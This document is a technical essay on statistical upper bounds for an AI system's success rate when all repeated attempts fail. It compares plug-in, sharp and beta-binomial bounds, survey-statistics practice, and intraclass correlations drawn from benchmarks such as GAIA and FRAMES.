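The result belongs to a well-studied family of problems: finding the possible values of an average when only some moments of a distribution are known. Here the known moments are the means of p and p². *Primitive Sequences for Probability Measures on Compact Intervals* (2026) proves that with two known moments, distributions on at most three points attain the sharp bounds on the average of any polynomial. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) describes two special distributions that match a given set of moments, one that puts probability on the upper end of the range and one that doesn't. With two moments on the range from 0 to 1, the second is the distribution on 0 and p*.

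To calculate the upper bound, the evaluator sets the chance of no success at one task to 0.05^(1/k), where k is the number of tasks, and solves for π. With the correlation capped at 0.3, the bound for 20 tasks with ten attempts each is 4.7%. In the corresponding worst case, the system can solve 14% of tasks and succeeds on a third of its attempts at them. Ten attempts at a solvable task would all fail less than 2% of the time. Nearly all of the 5% chance of seeing no success therefore comes from samples that contain no solvable task.

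With the cap, repeated attempts lower the bound, but only the first few lower it much. With 20 tasks and a cap of 0.3, the bound falls as follows.

| Attempts per task | Sharp upper bound at a cap of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% |
| 2 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| no limit | 4.6% |

After ten attempts, more attempts could lower the bound by only 0.1 percentage points. Spreading the same 200 attempts over 40 tasks, five per task, would lower it to 2.7%.

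The same method works with a few successes if the evaluator counts the tasks with at least one success. For a given success rate π, the population with two types of task has the lowest probability q that a task is counted. The evaluator therefore computes the binomial upper limit on q and finds the π at which this population's q equals that limit. For one successful task out of 20, the upper bound on π is 21.6% without a cap on the correlation, 14.2% with a cap of 0.6, and 7.8% with a cap of 0.3.

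This population cannot serve as a pessimistic model for every question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, looks for the prior distribution that gives the most cautious conclusion consistent with an assessor's partial knowledge. It finds that this prior depends on the quantity being assessed, and that using the worst case from a different question always gives an overly optimistic conclusion. An evaluator who switches from counting successful tasks to counting successful attempts would therefore have to solve for the worst case again. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the worst-case distribution also depends on whether any of the software's observed failures were consecutive.

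### Three bounds compared

The table compares the sharp bound with the plug-in bound and a bound from the beta-binomial model, for 20 tasks with ten failed attempts each. The sharp bound treats the given ICC as an upper limit, while the other two treat it as the true value.

| ICC | Plug-in bound | Sharp bound | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
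| 0.3 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 9.1% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.9 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

All three agree when the ICC is 0 or 1, because those values determine how p varies. They differ in between because the design effect matches a variance, while the chance of an all-zero record depends on the whole distribution of p, especially near zero. Populations with the same success rate and ICC can therefore have very different chances of producing 200 failures. Each population below has a success rate of 3.4% and an ICC of 0.3.

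| Population of tasks | Chance that all 200 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 1% of tasks always solved, the rest with p = 2.4% | 0.6% |
| p follows a beta distribution | 5% |
| 11% of tasks with p = 32%, the rest with p = 0 | 11% |

The first population has the lowest possible chance of an all-zero record for this success rate and ICC, because the system has a small chance of success on every task and 200 failures are therefore very unlikely. The last has the highest, because the system cannot succeed on most tasks and the sample may easily miss the others. The beta distribution falls in between. It gives about 63% of tasks a p below 0.1%, but another 27% lie between 0.1% and 10%, where the last population has no tasks. Those tasks contribute little to the success rate, but over ten attempts they often produce a single success, which rules out an all-zero record.

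These populations all have a design effect of 3.7, so the plug-in formula gives each of them the same 15% chance of an all-zero record. That is higher than is possible for any population with this success rate and ICC.

The overstatement comes from how the design effect averages. When successes are rare, the design effect is close to the average number of successes at a task, averaged over successes, so a task with many successes counts many times. The chance of an all-zero record depends on the average over tasks with at least one success. If one task has ten successes and another has one, the average is 5.5 over the two tasks but 9.2 over the 11 successes. The plug-in bound uses something close to the larger figure, so it overstates how clustered the successes are.

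The plug-in bound is still not always conservative. With 100 attempts at each of the 20 tasks and an ICC of 0.6, it is 8.6%, while the sharp bound is 8.8%. With so many attempts, nearly every solvable task in the worst case has close to the same number of successes, so the two averages are almost equal. The design effect formula also uses ρ where the slightly higher sibling pass rate p* would be more accurate, and this small error now pushes the plug-in bound below the level that guarantees 95% confidence.

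Kaur's reporting template rules out the plug-in bound for a different reason. The exact binomial interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. The template allows the beta-binomial model and generalized estimating equations, a regression method for clustered data. The regression method doesn't help with an all-zero record because it estimates the error from variation in the data, and there is none. The beta-binomial model does give a bound, but at an ICC of 0.3 it lowers the bound from 5.4% to 3.4%, so an evaluator who follows the template to be more rigorous gets a more optimistic result.

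Whether that optimism is justified depends on how the system fails. If tasks require skills that the system either has or lacks, p may be practically zero for many tasks while the system has a good chance at others, which is close to the worst case. A beta distribution suits a system whose chance of success varies gradually from task to task. An evaluator can't tell these two cases apart from an all-zero record, so the sharp bound is the safer choice when they have only a cap on the ICC, and it is no harder to compute.

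### How official surveys report a proportion of 0%

Survey statisticians often face the same problem, because many surveys sample people in clusters and some include no cases of a rare condition. The plug-in bound is based on an interval that Edward Korn and Barry Graubard designed for rare outcomes. Their examples in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* were HIV infection and cocaine use.

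Korn and Graubard's method estimates the effective sample size as p̂(1−p̂) divided by the estimated variance of p̂, then multiplies it by a factor that allows for uncertainty in the variance when there are few clusters. The SAS documentation, *Confidence Limits for Proportions*, gives this factor as the squared ratio of two t quantiles, one for the number of observations and one for the degrees of freedom. For 20 tasks with ten attempts each, it would reduce the effective sample size by 11%. By default, SAS also caps the adjusted figure at the actual number of observations, as Korn and Graubard recommended.

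When p̂ is 0, its estimated variance is also 0, and the effective sample size is 0/0. In this case, the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) says analysts should use the actual sample size to calculate the interval (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). If the estimate meets the other criteria, analysts flag it for review by a clearance official, who decides whether to publish it. In some large reports, an automated process may suppress all flagged estimates without review.

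When the estimate is 0, the agency's published code, written by Crescent Martin, sets the effective sample size to the number of observations and skips the degrees-of-freedom factor. It sets the lower limit to 0 and takes the upper limit from a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% above it. For n failed attempts, the upper limit is therefore 1 − 0.025^(1/n). With 200 failed attempts, this gives 1.8%, compared with 1.5% for a one-sided 95% bound. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent.

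The code also shows how an estimate of 0 is handled, which the written standard leaves unclear. The standard suppresses estimates with an interval between 5 and 30 percentage points wide if the width is more than 130% of the estimate. Calculating this relative width for an estimate of 0 would require dividing by zero. The program leaves the relative width missing, and because SAS treats a missing number as smaller than any other, the estimate passes the test and goes to review. This affects zero estimates from samples of 30 to 71 observations.

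*kg nchs* (Ward, 2019), which presents a command for the statistical package Stata, includes an example of how much the rule can matter. In a survey of visits to US doctors, none of the 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved a patient with congestive heart failure. The command kept the effective sample size at 376 and gave an upper limit of 0.98%. There were some cases among the 440 visits by Hispanic women aged 65 and over, and the effective sample size fell to 119. With the same design effect, the men's upper limit would have been about 3.6%. The men's true design effect may well have been smaller, but it can't be estimated from a sample with no cases.

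Korn and Graubard knew about this weakness and illustrated it in their original paper with an example that Ashley, Lee and Barden quote in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*. In a population divided into clusters of 100, every unit is positive in 10% of the clusters and none is positive in the rest. A survey that samples ten whole clusters finds no positive units 35% of the time. The method then treats the 1,000 observations as independent and gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true proportion is 10%. The assumption-free bound, applied to the ten clusters, would give an upper limit of 25.9%, which is above the true proportion.

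Ashley and colleagues, auditors at the US Government Accountability Office, tested the method on simulated audits, with 1,000 samples for each combination of sample size and true proportion. In a design that heavily over-sampled a small part of the population, the intervals missed the true value far too often, and the auditors traced the problem to samples with an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. A second design took ten transactions from each sampled cluster, which is closer to repeated attempts at AI tasks. Its intervals also missed the true value too often when the sample had few clusters. The auditors describe the result as additional, unmeasured audit risk and advise caution when a sample from an inefficient design yields 0% or 100%.

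Larger comparisons of survey intervals may not cover all-zero samples. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) compared eight types of interval but excluded every sample with an estimated variance of 0, including all-zero samples. Even in the remaining samples, every type of interval contained the true value too rarely when the data were clustered and the design effect came from a simple variance estimate.

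The NCHS rule does less harm in surveys where the ICC is small, but it can fail badly in AI evaluations with repeated attempts. If a system always solves one task in fifty and no others, the 67% of evaluations that contain no success would each give an upper limit of 1.8%, below the true rate of 2%. The official's review would be the only safeguard, and it would have to rely on information from outside the record.

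The agency's other criteria would be stricter if they used a realistic effective sample size. NCHS suppresses any estimate with an effective sample size below 30, and 20 tasks with ten attempts each fall below that level when the ICC exceeds 0.63. An evaluator who uses survey software on an all-zero record can avoid the problem by entering one observation per task. The software then receives 20 zeros instead of 200 and gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9%.

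## Why the correlation changes with the success rate

For 20 tasks with ten failed attempts each, capping the ICC at 0.3 lowers the upper bound on the success rate from 13.9% to 4.7%. An evaluator can measure the ICC only where the system sometimes succeeds, usually on easier tasks. The ICC is the variance of p divided by π(1−π), and both change as tasks get harder. An ICC measured on tasks with a 50% success rate can therefore be much too high or much too low for tasks with a 1% success rate.

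### A threshold model

Suppose each attempt has a hidden score

X = √r·T + √(1−r)·E,

where T is the same for all attempts at a task and E is new for each attempt. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the hidden scores of two attempts at the same task have correlation r. An attempt passes if its score exceeds a cut-off. Harder tasks correspond to a higher cut-off, which lowers the success rate and leaves r unchanged.

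The pass/fail ICC is then

ρ = [P(both scores exceed the cut-off) − π²] / [π(1−π)].

At a 50% success rate this simplifies to arcsin(r)/90°, so a hidden correlation of 0.5 gives 30°/90°, or 0.33. At other success rates, the bivariate normal distribution gives the following values.

| Success rate | ICC if r = 0.5 | ICC if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
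| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The ICC falls with the success rate because rare successes depend more on luck. With r = 0.5 and a 50% success rate, the cut-off is 0 and passing attempts have an average score of 0.80. Other attempts at the same tasks average half of that, 0.40, which is still above the cut-off, and 67% of them pass. At a 1% success rate, the cut-off is 2.33 and passing attempts average 2.67, but other attempts at the same tasks average only 1.33, and 13% of them pass. Clearing such a high cut-off usually takes both an easy task and a lucky attempt, and the other attempts have only the easy task in common with the one that passed.

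If this model is right, an ICC from easier tasks is a cautious choice. An evaluator who measured an ICC of 0.33 at a 50% success rate and used it as a cap would get a sharp upper bound of 5.2% for the 20 failed tasks. The threshold model with r = 0.5 gives a bound of 2.4%, because the ICC at a 2.4% success rate is 0.16.

The ICC also falls with the success rate when scores are not normally distributed. *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2021) uses a logistic version of the model, in which the log-odds of p vary across clusters with a fixed standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the ICC was 0.037 at a 50% success rate and 0.015 at 10%.

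### Rare outcomes in medical data

Medical researchers call the share of people with an outcome its prevalence. Prevalence corresponds to the success rate here, and a clinic or village corresponds to a task.

*Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data* (Gulliford, Adams and colleagues, 2005) covers 188 ICCs from a database of UK general practices and 136 from a review of outcomes in community and health services. In both collections, rarer outcomes had lower ICCs. Between a prevalence of 40% and one of 1%, the predicted ICC fell from 0.075 to 0.008 in the practice database and from 0.046 to 0.002 in the review.

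These predictions come from straight lines fitted to the logarithm of the ICC against the logarithm of prevalence. A slope of 0 would mean the ICC doesn't depend on prevalence, and a slope of 1 would mean it is proportional to prevalence. The slope was 0.61 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.69) in the practice database and 0.91 (0.81 to 1.01) in the review. An outcome ten times rarer therefore had an ICC about a quarter as large in the practice database and about an eighth as large in the review.

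Both slopes come from comparing different outcomes, so they may partly reflect the kind of outcome rather than its prevalence. Chatfield and Farewell point out that almost half of the ICCs in the practice database concern how often doctors prescribed antibiotics. Outcomes that depend on doctors' habits tend to have higher ICCs than clinical events. If those outcomes are also more common, this difference would produce some of the slope even if prevalence had no effect on the ICC.

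Macleod, Bailey and colleagues avoided this problem in *Estimating the intracluster correlation coefficient for trachomatous inflammation‐follicular* by studying a single outcome, a sign of the infectious eye disease trachoma. They analysed 261 surveys of children in Ethiopia, Mozambique and Nigeria. The pooled ICC was 0.015 in surveys with a prevalence below 5% and 0.111 in those with 30% or more.

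The ICC differed just as much between countries. The pooled ICC was 0.042 in Ethiopia and 0.007 in Nigeria when prevalence was below 5%, and 0.114 and 0.022 when it was 30% or more. So the ICC was higher in Ethiopian surveys where the disease was rare than in Nigerian surveys where it was common. Fieldwork may explain part of the gap, since Ethiopia tended to send different teams to different villages, and differences between examiners could look like differences between villages. Because the ICC varied so much, Macleod and colleagues advise survey planners to err towards a high ICC.

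The trachoma data also don't cover the rarest outcomes. Macleod and colleagues excluded 111 surveys with a prevalence below 2% because they expected the data to be too sparse for a reliable ICC. They excluded eight more because the estimated ICC was negative.

An effective treatment changes prevalence, so the ICC can differ between the treatment and control groups even within a single medical trial. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* therefore recommends estimating the ICC separately for each group.

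### The tetrachoric correlation

If the threshold model holds, the evaluator can carry over r instead of the ICC, because r stays constant when the cut-off moves. Statisticians call an estimate of r from pass/fail data a tetrachoric correlation. It is the hidden correlation that best explains how often both attempts in a pair pass, both fail or only one passes.

The manual for Stata's *tetrachoric* command illustrates the difference with 1,000 simulated pairs of hidden scores, drawn with a correlation of 0.4. About 85% of the first scores and 15% of the second exceed the cut-off. The ordinary correlation between the pass/fail results is 0.13, while the tetrachoric estimate is 0.39. The gap is partly due to the difference in pass rates, which alone keeps an ordinary correlation below 1. Two attempts at the same randomly drawn task have the same pass rate, so their ICC can reach 1 at any success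 rate.

For rare outcomes, the ICC can differ greatly between the hidden and observed scales. Chatfield and Farewell describe a hospital cleaning trial whose planners assumed an ICC of 0.3 for infections with an expected prevalence of 0.15%. Before the cleaning programme began, the actual prevalence was 0.04%, and the ICC was 0.0001 on the observed scale and 0.1 on the hidden logistic scale.

*Genetic Evaluation of Beef Sires Using a Beef‐on‐Dairy Crossbred Reference Population* converts between the scales with a formula by Dempster and Lerner. The formula multiplies the hidden-scale value by z²/[π(1−π)], where z is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. With r = 0.5, it gives an ICC of 0.32 at a 50% success rate, close to the exact 0.33. At 1% it gives 0.036, less than a third of the exact 0.12. The formula is an approximation for small correlations, so an evaluator who applied it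 to strongly correlated attempts would report an upper bound that is too low.

The tetrachoric correlation also can't be estimated usefully from records with almost no successes. Stata's faster estimator returns −1 if no pair contains two passes and 1 if no pair contains a pass followed by a failure. With one success in 200 attempts, and each pair counted in both orders, the estimate is −1. A record with no successes meets both conditions. The evaluator must therefore estimate r on easier tasks and assume that it stays the same on harder ones.

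### Crespi's R coefficient

Crespi, Wong and Wu tried to separate clustering from prevalence without assuming hidden scores. In *A new dependence parameter approach to improve the design* (2011), they proposed a coefficient that Rosner had originally developed for eye data:

R = 1 + ρ(1−π)/π.

R equals the sibling pass rate divided by π. An R of 3 means that an attempt is three times as likely to succeed when another attempt at the same task has succeeded. Chatfield and Farewell note that R is also 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of p, so it stays constant whenever every p changes by the same factor. If a weaker system is a tenth as likely to succeed at every task, R does not change, but the ICC falls at least tenfold.

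Crespi and colleagues suggested that R "may be less influenced" by prevalence than the ICC, citing data from earlier studies. Mbekwe Yepnang, Caille and colleagues (2019), in *A note about the R Coefficient, the intraclass correlation coefficient*, tested this with algebra for clusters of two people and simulations of larger clusters. The ICC was highest at a prevalence of 50%, while R kept falling as prevalence rose from 0% to 100%. *Is the R coefficient of interest in cluster randomized trials* (2020) adds that sample sizes calculated from the ICC gave trials power closer to the intended level than those calculated from R.

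In the threshold model with r = 0.5, R rises from 1.3 at a 50% success rate to 12.9 at 1%. An evaluator who assumed that R stayed at 1.3 would estimate the ICC at the 1% rate as 0.003 instead of 0.12. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that the coefficient of variation and the ICC can't both stay constant when prevalence changes. It recommends the ICC for sample size calculations unless prevalence is very small.

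The table gives a rough comparison of these measures by converting the ICCs that Gulliford and colleagues predicted into each one. The log-odds conversion uses an approximation from Chatfield and Farewell.

| Measure | Practices, 1% prevalence | Practices, 40% | Review, 1% | Review, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Correlation of normal hidden scores | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
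| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| R | 1.79 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

The correlation of normal hidden scores is fairly stable in the practice database but more than doubles in the review. The standard deviation of the log-odds is almost constant in the review but not in the practice database. R falls towards 1 in both. Hidden-scale measures therefore transfer across success rates better than the ICC in these data, but the hidden scale that works better differs between the two collections. Normal and logistic scores differ mainly in their tails, which an evaluator needs to predict what happens when successes are rare.

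*Association of intracluster correlation measures with outcome prevalence for binary outcomes* (2021), a later paper from the group behind the R simulations, compares a wider set of measures. Its simulations cover the ICC, the tetrachoric correlation, the median odds ratio (a typical ratio between the odds in two randomly chosen clusters) and the variance partition coefficient (the share of variance that a regression model attributes to clusters). The paper also proposes a new measure, which compares an ICC estimate with the highest ICC theoretically possible at that prevalence under certain assumptions.

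Every measure changed with prevalence. A tetrachoric correlation computed with Kirk's method changed less than the others when the intracluster correlation was about 0.05. At lower values, such as 0.01, the researchers preferred the ANOVA estimate of the ICC. Repeated runs of language models have produced ICCs of 0.5 or higher, so this ranking may not hold for them.

### Limits on plausible variation

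Chatfield and Farewell also proposed an upper limit on the ICC that depends on prevalence. They started from the maximum entropy distribution, which spreads the values of p as evenly as possible between 0 and 1 for a given mean, and suggested that p will rarely vary more between real clusters than it does under this distribution.

For a mean of 50%, the maximum entropy distribution is uniform and has an ICC of one third. For a low mean π, it is close to an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The variance of p is then about π², and dividing by π(1−π) gives an ICC of about π/(1−π). Chatfield and Farewell turned this into a rule of thumb that a plausible ICC is no higher than the smallest of the prevalence, 1 minus the prevalence, and one third. At a prevalence of 1%, the limit is 0.01, just above the 0.008 that Gulliford and colleagues predicted from the practice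 database.

The rule would greatly lower the upper bound on the success rate for an all-zero record. An ICC of π/(1−π) corresponds to an R of 2, so under the rule one success can at most double the chance that another attempt at the same task succeeds. For 20 tasks with ten failures each, the sharp upper bound would be 1.6%, barely above the 1.5% for independent attempts.

Some medical outcomes have ICCs above the maximum entropy limit. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance of severe maternal morbidity* reports an ICC of 0.370 for one category of causes of bleeding after birth, which had a prevalence of 11.2%. The 95% interval, 0.130 to 0.610, is entirely above the limit of 0.125 at that prevalence. The paper's table lists dozens of outcomes, so one such interval could be chance. The ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 from repeated runs on a code benchmark are harder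 to dismiss as chance, because the limit is at most one third at any success rate.

Chatfield and Farewell call their judgments of plausibility tentative and specific to each application. They accept that ICCs close to 1 may occur if patients in different clusters receive very different care. They designed the rule to stop trial planners from assuming ICCs so high that trials become larger than necessary. An evaluator with an all-zero record has the opposite worry, because assuming too low an ICC makes the system look less capable than it may be.

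### When solvable tasks become rarer

If a system always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, the ICC stays at 1 whether the system solves half of the tasks or one in a thousand. Harder task sets contain fewer tasks that the system can solve, but it still solves those every time.

The ICC can even rise as the success rate falls. Suppose the system succeeds on 60% of its attempts at solvable tasks and never succeeds at the others. If half of the tasks are solvable, the success rate is 30% and the ICC is 0.43. If only one task in 60 is solvable, the success rate is 1% and the ICC is 0.60. The sibling pass rate is 60% in both cases, and the ICC approaches that value as the success rate nears zero.

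The same ICC on easier tasks can therefore lead to very different ICCs on harder ones. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the easier tasks, the success rate is 50% and the ICC is 0.33. The table shows three ways the success rate could fall to 1% and, for each, the chance that an evaluation of 20 tasks with ten attempts per task contains no success.

| How the success rate falls from 50% to 1% | Sibling pass rate | ICC | Chance that all 200 attempts fail |
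|---|---|---|---|
| p becomes 50 times smaller on every task | 1.3% | 0.003 | 14% |
| the cut-off rises, with r = 0.5 | 13% | 0.12 | 25% |
| p drops to 0 on 49 of every 50 tasks and stays the same on the rest | 67% | 0.66 | 69% |

Medical data mostly resemble the first two rows. A rare disease or complication is usually uncommon in every clinic, and there are almost no clinics where every patient has it. The fall in the ICC that Gulliford and colleagues found therefore comes from how such conditions are distributed across clinics, and the definition of the ICC does not require it.

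An AI system may fail for a reason that has no close medical counterpart, such as lacking a skill that most of the hard tasks require. If the few remaining tasks don't need that skill, the system can be as reliable on them as it was on easier ones. The last row shows this case. An evaluator who lowered the ICC in line with the medical data would then set the upper bound much too low. Even the measured 0.33 would be only half the true ICC.

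## Borrowing a value from easier tasks or earlier models

An evaluator who cannot measure the ICC on the tasks at hand can borrow a value from easier tasks that the same system sometimes solves, or from another model's results on similar tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* contains enough repeated attempts to test both approaches, with 64 per question for most models.

### The GAIA and FRAMES experiments

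GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require an AI assistant to reason, calculate and use tools. Level 1 questions take up to five steps, Level 2 questions take five to ten, and Level 3 questions can take any number. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later GPT-5, answered the questions using web search.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
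|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

Suppose another system fails all ten attempts at each of 26 tasks like those on Level 3. With GPT-4o's ICC of 0.304, the 260 attempts have an effective sample size of 70, and the plug-in bound is 4.2%. With GPT-5's ICC of 0.629, the effective sample size is 39 and the bound is 7.4%. The sharp bounds are slightly lower, at 3.7% and 7.1%.

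Borrowing too low an ICC is unsafe because it makes the bound too tight. If the true ICC is 0.629 and the evaluator borrows 0.304, a system with a success rate of 4.2% could fail all 260 attempts up to 17% of the time, although the evaluator has promised an error rate of 5%. Borrowing too high an ICC does not make a capable system look weak, because the bound still holds, but it is looser than necessary. If the true ICC is 0.304 and the evaluator borrows 0.629, the evaluator would need about 46 tasks instead of 26 to bring the bound back down to 4.2%. Running the extra tasks takes time and money, and a developer might add safeguards it did not need.

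Borrowing an ICC from easier questions would have been safe here. Both models had a lower ICC on Level 3 than on Level 1 or Level 2, so a value from either easier level would have made the Level 3 bound looser than necessary.

An evaluator who borrowed GPT-4o's Level 3 value for GPT-5 would have set the bound too low, because it is less than half of GPT-5's. On FRAMES, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, the older model's value would have been too high. On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-4o with search had an ICC of 0.735 at a success rate of 63.5%, and GPT-5 had 0.496 at 77.3%. The difference in success rates explains little of the drop in ICC, because the threshold model predicts an ICC of about 0.72 for GPT-5.

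A lower success rate doesn't always come with a lower ICC either. The same paper ran seven models on a mixed sample of 50 GAIA questions. Their success rates ranged from 13% to 59%, but all seven ICCs were between 0.67 and 0.77. The weakest model, Qwen3-235B, had an ICC of 0.736.

### Adjusting for the lower success rate

The GAIA results can also be used to test the adjustment that the threshold model suggests. GPT-4o's ICC of 0.662 on Level 2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between hidden scores. If that correlation stayed the same on Level 3, where the success rate was 6.6%, the ICC would be 0.60. The same calculation from Level 1 gives 0.48, but the observed ICC on Level 3 was 0.304.

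Both predictions moved in the right direction but not far enough. For the 26 failed tasks, they give plug-in bounds of 7.1% and 5.9%, compared with 4.2% from the observed ICC, so an evaluator who relied on the model would have been too cautious.

Level 3 has only 26 questions, so its ICC is uncertain even after 64 attempts at each. If GPT-4o had succeeded on every attempt at one of the questions it never solved, its success rate would have been 10.4% instead of 6.6%, and its ICC 0.54 instead of 0.30. This uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so more attempts at the same questions would not reduce it.

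### Upward bias in published ICCs

The ICCs for GAIA and FRAMES are slightly too high because the paper estimates the variation between questions as the variance of the questions' average scores. Those averages differ partly because some questions are harder and partly because of luck in a limited number of attempts, and the formula does not subtract the part due to luck.

The size of the error follows from the number of attempts. With m attempts per question, luck adds 1/m of the within-question variance to the variance of the averages. On average, therefore,

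published ICC / (1 − published ICC) ≈ ρ/(1−ρ) + 1/m.

A reader can correct a published value by subtracting 1/m from the ratio on the left and converting the result back into an ICC. The paper reports Level 3 results for several numbers of attempts, so a reader can try the correction.

| Attempts per question | GPT-4o, published | GPT-4o, corrected | GPT-5, published | GPT-5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
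| 2 | 0.428 | 0.20 | 0.686 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.27 | 0.658 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.28 | 0.636 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.29 | 0.631 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.313 | 0.30 | 0.631 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.30 | 0.629 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes from the falling values that complex questions need at least 32 attempts before the ICC settles. For GPT-5, the corrected value is the same after two attempts as after 64. GPT-4o's corrected value rises instead, mostly over the first few attempts. GPT-4o succeeded so rarely that two attempts per question gave little information.

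The bias is largest when there are few attempts per question. If attempts were independent and every question equally hard, the uncorrected formula would give an ICC of about 1/(m+1) for m attempts per question, or 0.33 for two attempts, instead of 0. This error raises the upper bound on the success rate, which makes the bound more cautious. For the 26 failed tasks, the uncorrected ICC of 0.428 gives a plug-in bound of 5.4%, while the corrected value from 64 attempts gives 4.1%. The corrected value from only two attempts gives 3.2%, so an estimate can still be wrong because of noise after the bias is removed.

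Anyone borrowing an ICC needs to know which estimator produced it. The ANOVA estimator already subtracts the within-task variation, so correcting its result for that variation again would make the ICC too low.

### ICCs at success rates near zero

Few benchmarks report an ICC, but many report enough for a reader to calculate one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to calculate a standard error that includes the variation between tasks. With such a standard error for k tasks and m attempts each, the design effect formula gives

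design effect = km × (standard error)² / [π(1−π)]

ρ = (design effect − 1) / (m − 1).

The method works well on the results of Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, with about 100 tasks in each of five business areas. They ran each model 20 times on every task. The table shows the ICCs implied by their standard errors for the three weakest models that they had not fine-tuned.

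| Business area | Qwen3.5-9B | Grok-4.3 | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.24 (19.9% success) | 0.44 (43.9%) | 0.33 (11.3%) |
| Travel booking | 0.16 (4.7%) | 0.32 (15.1%) | 0.33 (9.0%) |
| Consulting firm support | 0.32 (2.3%) | 0.32 (9.6%) | 0.09 (0.7%) |
| Bank IT support | 0.68 (1.2%) | 0.25 (1.8%) | 0.10 (1.2%) |
| Car insurance | 0.07 (0.7%) | 0.15 (2.6%) | 0.16 (1.3%) |

Retail was the easiest area for all three models. If an evaluator had used each model's retail ICC for the four harder areas, two of the 12 borrowed values would have been clearly too low, both for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Most of the others would have been cautious.

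The threshold model gives mixed results on the same data. From Qwen3.5-9B's retail results, it predicts an ICC of 0.07 in car insurance, which matches the observed value, but 0.09 in bank IT support, where the observed value was 0.68.

A single task explains the second result. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 24 of 2,080 attempts at the bank's tasks, and its standard error can be as large as reported only if about 18 of those successes were on one task. Without that task, the remaining successes would be so scattered that the ICC would be about 0. Mistral-Large-3 also succeeded in 24 of 2,080 attempts at the same tasks, but its successes were spread more widely and its ICC was 0.10.

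For 20 tasks with ten failures each, the plug-in bound is 2.8% if the ICC is 0.10 and 10.1% if it is 0.68. A random sample of 20 of the bank's 104 tasks would have had an 81% chance of missing the one task that Qwen3.5-9B solved reliably.

Models also differ when successes are common. *Bank-World* reports pass², the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed. This is the average of p², so

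ρ = (pass² − π²) / [π(1−π)].

On the benchmark's 25 multi-turn tasks, the ICC was 0.12 for Grok 4.7, 0.30 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.41 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.75 for GPT-6.1 Sol, though their success rates were all between 36.5% and 44%. The ICC estimates are rough because there are only 25 tasks, but the pass counts differ in the same way. Grok passed no task on all eight attempts and had mixed results on 22 tasks. Sol passed five tasks every time, failed 11 every time and had mixed results on only nine.

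The ICC also depends on the kind of task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), a small coding agent built on Google's Gemma 4 succeeded in 19.5% of its attempts to fix software bugs, almost the same success rate as Qwen3.5-9B had in retail. Run-to-run variation made up about a third of the total variance, so the agent's ICC was about 0.66, compared with 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. The agent failed 83 of 128 tasks on all eight runs and solved ten on all eight.

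A newer version of a model can have a much higher ICC on the same tasks. Li and colleagues report an ICC of 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 on car insurance tasks, where its success rate was 8.3%, and an ICC of 0.79 for Claude Opus 5, which succeeded 65.8% of the time. As with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA Level 3, the earlier model's value would have been too low for its successor.

### Task selection

The ICC also depends on which tasks the evaluator selects. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the evaluator selects the first task 75% of the time, the success rate is 35% and the ICC is 0.30. If the evaluator selects it 95% of the time, the success rate falls to 23% and the ICC to 0.10, although the agent has not changed.

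Real task sets can differ more than their descriptions suggest. Nguyen compared two versions of the coding agent on local tasks and on the hidden tasks of a public competition. The versions succeeded in 20% and 23% of their runs on local tasks but solved only 6% and 5% of the hidden tasks. The local set contained only the 579 of 653 original tasks that loaded correctly and passed a validation step, but Nguyen did not test whether this filtering explains the gap.

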